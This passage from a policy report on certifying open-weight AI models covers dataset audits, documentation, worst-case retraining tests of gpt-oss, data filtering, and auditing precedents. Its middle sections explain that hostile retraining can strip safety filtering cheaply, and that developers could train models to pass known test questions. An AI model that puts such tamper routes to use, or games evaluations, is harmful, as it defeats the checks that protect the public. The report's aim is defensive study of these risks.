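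LAION (2024) released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links on 30 August 2024. It had compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection groups and with Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed. Many of the other removed links were probably dead. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had sent because they might expose private information about children.

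The tip, the audit and the repair all depended on access to the data. LAION had filtered the links before first publishing them, so it could have honestly told a certifier that it had taken precautions against illegal images. It now advises other developers not to rely on such filters alone. If a company had trained a model on the same links and kept the list secret, outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem.

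One counter-argument is that disclosure revealed this harm without preventing it. Developers had already trained models on the dataset, and cleaning the list did not change those models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the new version of the dataset but called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. One of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after the audit.

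Publishing the data can also spread the harm. Everyone who had downloaded LAION-5B held the illegal links, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. LAION's partial solution lets people with old copies compare them with the new list and delete any links that no longer appear. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so the comparison does not show which few are illegal.

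The cleaned dataset is also harder to get. Its licence is open source, but people must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download it. A certifier that insists on data being available without asking permission would have to decide whether these requirements are acceptable.

The counter-argument is right about the timing, but that justifies adding a check before release, not keeping data closed. A certifier could require developers to compare their images with the hash lists before training, as LAION now recommends. This criterion does well on the four tests. LAION-5B would have failed it, a child-protection organisation could repeat the comparison, and the harm is grave. Later users can still add illegal images of their own, but they cannot recover images from the weights that were excluded from training.

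A rule that requires only open data does less well. Many developers would fail it and anyone can check compliance, but it reduces harm only if someone with the right skills examines the data. It also covers only the original model, since anyone who retrains it may use undisclosed data.

Clean training data do not guarantee safe pictures either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image models trained only on pictures that a safety filter had labelled safe. The models still produced some unsafe images, and the rate rose to 23.1% when real photographs replaced synthetic ones. Further training on only safe pictures made the problem worse. A certifier that finds no illegal images in a dataset can therefore say that the developer did not use them, but not that the model cannot generate similar ones.

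### Risk assessments, tests and user guides

Process criteria require developers to look for problems before release and to document what they did. But a developer can produce the documentation without doing much of the work.

| Document | What it can show | What a careless applicant could submit | What a certifier could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Which harms the developer considered, and who might suffer them | A list of AI risks that would fit any model | Harms specific to this model, the evidence for each, and what the developer changed |
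| Bias test | Whether the model makes more mistakes with some groups | One average score, or scores only for groups that did well | Scores for groups chosen in advance, with the test data and code |
| Security test | Whether testers could make the model leak private data or ignore its instructions | A quick automated scan with every safeguard switched on | The testers' methods and successful attacks, in confidence if necessary |
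| Responsible-use guide | Where the model works and where it fails | A list of forbidden uses copied from another model | Known failures, with examples that users can try |

A developer of a speech-recognition model could satisfy the weak version of all four requirements in an afternoon. The stronger versions take more work but make false answers riskier for the developer. If the developer publishes its bias test, a sceptical user can rerun it. A reviewer can't rerun a risk assessment but can ask the clinics that the developer says it consulted.

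Published reports suggest that a certifier would have to press for such details. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in anything from about a sentence to a dedicated section. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do with its model after hostile modification. No developer mentioned a staged release or a method for tracing copies. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken precautions they did not report, but a certifier cannot give credit for precautions without evidence of them.

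Even developers who report a precaution often leave out the details that would let others judge it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading companies said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they knew the filter had worked. The paragraph on filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is typical. It lists the kinds of content the developers removed, including pornography and sensitive personal information, but gives no quantities. A certifier could ask for the share of documents removed and the filter's error rate on a labelled sample, both of which developers could supply without revealing anything dangerous.

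How well process criteria do on the four tests depends on what the certifier demands. No applicant will fail if the certifier accepts any document, but requiring tests that others can repeat means that careless applicants can fail and outsiders can check at least some of the claims. The harms these tests find are mostly ordinary failures, such as a model misunderstanding older speakers.

Even the best documents may no longer describe a model accurately after it is modified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, cites evidence that retraining a model on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken its safety behaviour. It tells developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training method, the model's tools or the form of release. A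 certifier can require this for the developer's own new versions, but not for versions that other people retrain and publish.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A result criterion sets a limit that the model must meet, regardless of its documentation. For dangerous capabilities, it is hard to decide which version of the model to test. Users can train away a model's safeguards, so the model must still meet the limit after it has been modified.

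Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous they could become if a skilled attacker retrained them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars who could retrain the larger model but not build one like it from scratch. They made versions that hardly ever refused requests and trained them to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

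The evaluation used two criteria. The absolute criterion was whether the model could reach the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The relative criterion was whether the release would add much to what people could already do with existing models.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

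The retraining hardly improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The model never did better than o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability, and OpenAI published the weights.

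The researchers also acknowledge several limits. Their training data were small and left out some relevant skills, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might therefore get more out of the model. But they did not retrain the three Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some scores had margins of error of several points.

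This study is a better model for certification than a test of refusals because it already assumes hostile retraining, so its result can still hold after someone retrains the model. But the result holds only for attackers no stronger than the one the testers imitated, so a certificate would have to state the assumed budget and methods. OpenAI also chose most of the tests, ran them and decided what the scores meant, which raises the separate problem of who should verify such results.

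Casper and colleagues also note that testers have no standard set of modifications to try, and that a safeguard may withstand one modification but fail against another. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model different scores. A certifier would have to set a test procedure in advance and revise it as attacks improve.

### Deep Ignorance and its critics

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained some models on ordinary web text and scientific documents, and others on the same material after filtering out passages related to biological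 threats.

The filter first searched for suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document that contained enough of them, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. This screening used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

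The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after further training on unrelated text, whereas the safeguards added later quickly stopped working. This matters for public-interest models because a university that adapts a model to a local language could unintentionally weaken its safeguards and may never test for this.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and less capable than competitors of similar size, and that a multiple-choice test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and no defence they tried withstood every combination of attacks. They concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". They mainly hope that attackers would struggle to obtain good training material. A research set of fairly harmless substitutes for such material, with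 its accompanying test, cost more than $200,000 to make.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. Yet in the gpt-oss study, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Even when a developer has filtered its data, a certifier would therefore still have to test the effect.

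Follow-up work in 2026 supports the claim that filtering training data reduces a model's knowledge, but casts doubt on how long the effect lasts under attack. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. The effect grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth.

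In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences and used in biotechnology research. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but about as good with other proteins as before. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The researchers estimate that undoing the filter in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

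Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that the absence of harmful information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. A newer training method delays relearning longer than filtering does, but still only briefly. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model recovered its medical knowledge after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, and a model trained with the new method did so after about 2.1 million. Both amounts are tiny compared with the models' original training data.

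Given these results, no certifier should yet call an open-weight model "tamper-resistant". Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of such models, and they think it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to deter misuse at all. A certifier can make narrower statements that stay true when new attacks appear, for example that the developer removed a described category of text and that the model reached a certain score after a specified amount of retraining.

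Filtering also has drawbacks for the public. The strict filter in Deep Ignorance removed many harmless documents, and a model with little information about viruses is less useful to someone who designs vaccines. A certifier might reasonably require such a filter for a general chatbot but not for a specialised research model, which would then need other evidence that its risk is acceptable.

### How the same score can mean different risks

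That evidence usually concerns the model's marginal risk, which is the harm expected if the developer publishes the model minus the harm expected if it does not. Nobody can measure either quantity well, so testers compare scores instead.

Suppose a certifier uses 100 tasks to measure how well a model can break into the kind of software hospitals run. Two developers apply for certification two years apart, and both models solve 60 tasks after hostile retraining. The certifier's limit for added capability is 5 tasks.

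| | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the candidate solves | 60 | 60 |
| Tasks the best downloadable model already solves | 35 | 62 |
| Tasks the release would add | 25 | 0 |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept |

The release would give attackers a much better tool in 2027 than they could otherwise download, but in 2029 they could use the older model instead. The comparison with existing models is fair only if the certifier retrains them in the same way, which Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do.

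An acceptable score can also become unacceptable. Suppose a biology model gets a certain score while every company that makes DNA to order checks its orders for dangerous sequences. If those checks later lapsed, a new model with the same score could do more damage, because a user could more easily turn its advice into a real organism. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a society's ability to withstand harm as part of the threshold, so the acceptable level of capability can change over time.

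A well-known problem with marginal-risk limits is that small increases can add up. Under the 5-task limit in the example, developers could go from 35 tasks to 60 in five releases without breaking the rule, although the certifier would have refused a single jump of that size. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. A certifier could limit the buildup by also setting an absolute ceiling and refusing any model above it, even if equally dangerous models are already available.

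A government that can ban releases would find such a ceiling hard to justify, because stopping the second of two equally dangerous models prevents little misuse. A certifier could justify it more easily, since it would only be declining to recommend the model. But refusing certification can still do harm, because a hospital that wants a model of that ability may choose an uncertified one that nobody has tested for bias or wrong dosages.

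The choice of baseline can also decide the result. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a closed model, assuming that attackers can often trick closed models into helping. But a company keeps control of its closed model, so a downloadable model with the same score may add more risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) still cited an estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six months to a year. For hacking, the lag may already have been shorter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July found a narrower gap, and that some open-weight systems were much cheaper to use at advertised prices. It adds that equal test scores are only one input to a decision about release.

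Tse and colleagues suggest restricted or staged release for models that fall between clear acceptance and clear refusal. Permanent restrictions, such as limiting downloads to approved users, would conflict with the freedom to use a model without permission, but a temporary stage before publication need not. Z.AI, for example, first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A certifier could require such a trial period and still insist that the final release be open to everyone.

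### What the tests cost and who could run them

Computing for a simple retraining test is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues completed four of their attacks in about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such attack at about $50. Expertise and test material cost more. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had experts write out more than 100 laboratory procedures, then had 12 scientists with doctorates answer the test questions to compare the model with people. OpenAI also had its own advanced training software and a budget that a university group could not match.

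Filtering training data costs more than testing a model, but little compared with training one. The Deep Ignorance filter ran for a day and a half on 80 processors. This comes to about $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume for that type of processor. Many small teams could not use the filter, because they adapt a model that somebody else has already trained and have no control over the data used to train it.

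A certifier or a funder could therefore commission one full worst-case study of each popular base model and let all the teams that build on it rely on the result, which would make more sense than charging every applicant for a separate study. If the testers assumed an attacker who could spend a million dollars on retraining, their estimate should normally cover a university that spends a few hundred dollars teaching the model a local language. The university would need a new test only if it added something the study had not covered, such as a large collection of virology papers or tools for attacking networks.

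A few organisations already have the skills for such studies. SecureBio tested gpt-oss with OpenAI, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute worked on both Deep Ignorance and the protein study. University laboratories could run the simpler retraining tests. There are probably too few specialists to examine every applicant, so a certifier would need a quick way to decide which models require their attention.

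A short questionnaire about what a model can do would be a better guide to which tests it needs than size or computing power alone. The largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues had only 3 billion parameters, but misuse of such models could help someone design a dangerous virus. A model that only recognises diseased leaves in photographs could skip the tests for biological and cyber risks, since nearly every model of its kind would pass them.

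A limit on ordinary errors would be more meaningful for the leaf model. A certifier could require it to recognise a given share of infected plants in photographs from several regions that the developer had not used for training. Agricultural colleges could run that test with a few thousand labelled pictures and an ordinary computer. Anyone who retrained the model for another crop could use the same method with new pictures.

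## Who checks the claims, and what withdrawal can do

A certifier can check a claim at three levels: self-declaration, where it takes the developer's word; document review, where it reads the developer's evidence; and independent testing, where somebody else tests the model. Suppose a developer claims that its medicines chatbot gives a wrong dosage in fewer than 2% of answers. Under self-declaration, the developer ticks a box to confirm this. In a document review, the certifier reads the developer's test report and may notice that every question was in English. In an independent test, someone with no stake in the result puts new questions to the chatbot and counts the mistakes.

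The Model Openness Framework relies on self-declaration, and the DPGA mostly reviews documents. Neither requires an independent test.

### What each level of checking adds

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 100 developers each submit one model and 30 of the models are unsafe. Each method wrongly rejects 5% of the 70 safe models, perhaps because of a badly completed form, so on average 66.5 of them pass. The methods differ in how many unsafe models they catch.

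| Method | Share of unsafe models caught | Unsafe models certified | Safe models certified | Unsafe share of certified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 0% | 30 | 66.5 | 31.1% |
| Document review | 20% | 24 | 66.5 | 26.5% |
| Independent test | 80% | 6 | 66.5 | 8.3% |

For document review, the last figure is 24 ÷ (24 + 66.5). Self-declaration leaves a buyer slightly worse off than choosing an applicant at random, because it rejects a few safe models and no unsafe ones. A label is informative only if the certifier rejects a larger share of unsafe models than of safe ones.

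The number of rejections is a poor guide to how well a review screens out unsafe models. The document review rejects 9.5% of applicants, but more than a quarter of the models it approves are unsafe.

A certifier could also review the documents first and test whatever passes. If the two methods' errors are independent, the unsafe share falls only from 8.3% to 7.1%. The testers would still have about ten fewer models to test, and the review can reveal things that testing a model would not, such as whether patients agreed to the use of their records.

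The result also depends on who applies. An easy label may attract careless developers, which economists call adverse selection. If half of the submitted models are unsafe as a result, the unsafe share of certified models rises to 45.7% with document review and 17.4% with testing.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

There is evidence of adverse selection at TRUSTe, an American organisation that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites, using data from the firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

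| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

The difference between sites with and without TRUSTe's seal remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of web address, and when he compared only sites that had forms or downloads. He blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, although three bad sites out of 287 are too few to establish that its members were better than average. BBBOnLine was also slow, having issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

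The comparison has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor penalised heavy junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict. He replies that users take such seals as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers of AI models could make the same mistake if a certifier tested a health chatbot only for bias and then called it "safe", since they might assume somebody had checked its dosage advice.

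TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, arguing that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe and the study could both be right, since the weak review in the example above also rejects nearly a tenth of applicants, and TRUSTe may have improved many sites that were still worse than average when they received the seal.

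TRUSTe rarely withdrew a seal. Edelman cites two revocations in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 led it to require any change. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

In November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, announced a settlement with TRUSTe, a privacy certifier. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year, but had skipped more than 1,000 rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. A regulator can therefore act against a certifier that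 skips checks it advertises. But the order did not set a minimum standard for privacy, and a certifier that openly promised very little would have been harder to accuse of deception.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can also have reasons to please the organisation they examine. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting factories there must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. The rules already let the regulator strike off dishonest auditors and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row.

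The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits.
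- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 7% of readings as above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The new system made false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement. Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary).

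The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a strong reason to clean up once the auditors reported honestly. A certifier can only refuse a label, so developers might respond less.

A certifier could still choose the testing laboratory itself, pay it from a common fund and repeat some of its tests. Repeating tests would remove few unsafe models directly. If the certifier in the earlier example independently tested a random fifth of the models that passed its document review, it would catch about four more unsafe ones, and the unsafe share would fall only from 26.5% to about 23%. Most of the benefit would have to come from applicants and reviewers taking more care because they expected a second check.

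A second laboratory can repeat a test of an open-weight model more easily than an inspection of a factory, because it can download the same file without arranging a visit. But developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the certifier would have to keep some questions secret until it had finished testing. It could then publish them so that others could repeat the tests.

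### A badge that developers award themselves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, chose self-declaration for its Best Practices Badge. Developers fill in a free web form about how they build and secure their software, and earn the badge once their answers meet the criteria. OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* explains that there are millions of open source projects and that paying outsiders to evaluate each one "does not scale". The badge website lists 11,547 projects (OpenSSF, *11547 Projects*).

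Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, describes the claims behind the badges as "mostly self-assertions". As safeguards, the answers are public, so users can challenge them, and software fills in or overrides some of them. For example, one criterion requires developers to log in with more than a password before they change sensitive parts of a project. GitHub has required this since March 2023, so the software can mark the criterion as met for any project hosted there.

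At any one time, only about 10% of the projects pursuing a badge have reached the lowest of the three original levels or higher. The criteria therefore exclude many projects, at least until their developers meet the remaining requirements or finish filling in the form. The figure does not show how many of the projects that earned a badge answered truthfully. OpenSSF considers the risk of false claims small but gives no measured rate.

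A certifier of AI models could automate similar checks, such as whether a release has a licence, a working link to the data, and weights that match the tested file. But software cannot verify whether a developer really asked rural clinics what might go wrong.

### What reviewers would find in model cards

Reviewers depend on developers' documentation, which for most models means the model card. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give a single score for the whole test, which can hide poor performance for one group of people.

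Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found one for 67% of models in 2025, with a median length of about 238 words. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, and safety-specific information for 75.2%. Many of the safety passages were general warnings that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or failures behind them. A model's popularity did not predict how much its developer wrote about safety. The developer's identity was a better predictor, with Meta and Google writing more than Alibaba's Qwen team.

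Safety documentation is worse outside the most popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covered about 98,000 models on Hugging Face, found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% and technical limitations for 16.7%. These figures may be too low, because the software probably missed information written in ordinary prose. It found no statements of intended use, although many cards contain one. But a smaller review of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), also found gaps. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and test scores, while about 40% did not mention any uses for which the model was unsuitable.

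A certifier that asked for a completed card would therefore exclude many models at first, but this might not last, because filling in a card takes little time. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, one Hugging Face employee wrote them in about 40 minutes each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately. The experiment suggests that developers gain from good documentation, but also that someone can write a respectable card without running a new safety test.

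### Independent audits in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

| Assurance level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Early pilots completed |
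| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal records and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

The proposal concerns closed models, and Brundage and colleagues note that only part of it applies to open-weight ones. Limited access is a major obstacle for auditors of closed models, who can often only send questions and read the answers. Open models largely remove this obstacle, which makes independent testing easier.

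A developer can publish weights, code and data without mentioning that it ran a bias test five times and reported the best result, or that an employee warned against the release. An auditor would need internal records and interviews to discover this. Even then, the auditor could miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits in other industries have a poor record of detecting it.

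Outsiders can also influence a release by reviewing the developer's own tests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it showed outside experts drafts of its worst-case study, and they criticised the method and recommended changes. This was document review, although the documents were much better than a model card.

There are not enough auditors to examine every model closely. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised auditing organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time. They describe a compromise from European product rules, under which manufacturers of many products can declare compliance themselves and display the CE mark. The manufacturer must test the product, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility, while authorities make spot checks. Riskier products also need an outside examiner.

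A certifier could similarly accept a declaration for a model that identifies leaf diseases and require an independent test for a health chatbot. Unlike the European authorities, it couldn't impose fines or order recalls, so it would need to make more spot checks or accept more false declarations. It would also have to resist moving risky products into the category that requires only a declaration. Boeing itself had come to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from managers.

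### What a certifier can withdraw

When a certifier finds that an approved model is unsafe, it can remove the model from its list and forbid the developer to display its certification mark. A certification mark is a kind of trademark that its owner lets others put on products that meet a published standard. A developer who keeps using the mark after losing the certificate can infringe the trademark, so the certifier can sue without proving that copyright covers model weights.

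In the United States, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration by failing to control who uses the mark or by refusing to certify products that meet the standard. A certifier should therefore publish its grounds for withdrawal in advance, and it would risk its registration if it delisted a model just because the model had become unpopular.

"Open source" is not a protected mark. The OSI gave up trying to register it in 1999 because it was too descriptive, and created a separate mark, "OSI Certified", that it could control. A developer who loses a certificate can therefore keep calling the model open source, though rules against misleading advertising may apply if the description is false.

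Suppose a certified model reads chest X-rays, and testers find that it often misses tuberculosis in children. Delisting would not affect copies that clinics have already downloaded, but it could change what other organisations do. A health ministry could stop buying products that contain the model. If its existing contracts require a listed model, it could make suppliers replace this one. Hugging Face could put a warning on the model's page or take the page down, which would reduce new downloads. A funder could hold back its next payment until the developer corrected the fault.

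These organisations would have to decide in advance to take notice of the list. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, and the same contracts could specify what happens when a certificate ends. The certifier could also email safety notices to clinics that had signed up for them, but it could not require clinics to sign up, and one that never did might keep using a model that misses sick children. Someone who uses a model for fraud has even less reason to consult the list, so delisting mainly helps against ordinary failures.

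Certifiers may hesitate to delist a model, since this can cost them a fee and amounts to admitting a mistake. An expiry date makes this reluctance less harmful. If each certificate ended automatically after a year, as the DPGA's recognition does, a skipped recheck would remove the label, whereas TRUSTe's seals stayed in place when it skipped rechecks. But a certificate could also expire because a volunteer forgot to return a form, which does not make the model dangerous. The list should therefore distinguish expired certificates from those withdrawn because of a fault, and give the reason, so that a hospital knows whether to switch the model off.

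A certifier that withdrew certification from every model with a newly discovered fault would give developers a reason to conceal faults. It could instead suspend the certificate and set a deadline for a corrected version. It would then withdraw the certificate permanently only if the developer missed the deadline or had submitted false evidence.

### Labels for modified models

A certifier should identify the exact file its testers examined by publishing the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a different hash, so a buyer can check in minutes whether a download is the certified version. The hash does not show whether a change matters, and whether a modified model keeps the label should depend on what changed.

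| Change | What remains true | What the developer could display |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads an identical copy under another name | All the findings | The mark, if the hash matches |
| Someone compresses the model to run on a phone | Facts about the training data, but perhaps not the test scores | The mark, after a short retest |
| A clinic retrains the model on local records | Facts about the original training data only | A statement that nobody has certified this version |
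| A company puts the unchanged model in an app with web search | Findings about the model, but not about the app | A statement that the certificate covers only the model |

The last case is easy to overlook because the hash still matches. Brundage and colleagues point out that new instructions, filters or tools can change how a system behaves even when the underlying model stays the same. A chatbot that gave correct dosages in the test might copy a wrong one from a website.

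People who modify a certified model will probably want to mention its origin, and trademark law usually lets them if the statement is true. The words "based on a certified model" could still mislead a busy buyer. The certifier could ask them to state the model's origin and what they changed in a plain sentence, without the certifier's logo.

Buyers and certifiers also need to know which models descend from which. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in a standard form which other models contributed to their own, for example by generating training data. They propose a safety card that includes this history. Researchers can already reconstruct many families of models from Hugging Face's records, but people can leave out the parent's name or publish elsewhere. If the X-ray model lost its certificate for missing tuberculosis in children, the versions that clinics had retrained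 might well miss it too. The certifier should therefore list the known descendants in the withdrawal notice and ask their developers to repeat the test.

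## Precedents from encryption and security tools

Long before language models could be downloaded, governments and hosting companies had to decide how to handle dual-use software, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Encryption protects the messages of banks and criminals alike. A program that demonstrates how to break into a server helps attackers, but also lets the server's owner check that a repair has worked. Much of this software stayed open, though the conditions applied sometimes to the publisher and sometimes to the exporter, host or buyer.

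### Encryption source code

In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the rules required him to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence to publish. He risked severe civil and criminal penalties for publishing without one.

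Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoning that source code is a form of speech. The judges also stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* notes. They held only that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds that they did not say at what point a program's function would outweigh its expressive content.

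The decision never became binding. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. According to Lawfare, the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his paper and code. Other courts have still cited the withdrawn opinion widely.

Other programmers benefited more from a change in the export regulations. In January 2000 the government created an exception for encryption source code, partly to "take into account the 'open source' approach to software development" (Federal Register, 2000). In 2009, according to archived guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, a developer could post the code online without a review but had to notify BIS and a second government office.

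The present rule requires even less. Published encryption source code is now outside the export regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an email with the code's internet address only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* reduces this to whether the code is publicly available and, if it uses non-standard cryptography, whether someone has sent the email. The code stays exempt even if its owner charges royalties on commercial products, which the 2000 exception did not allow.

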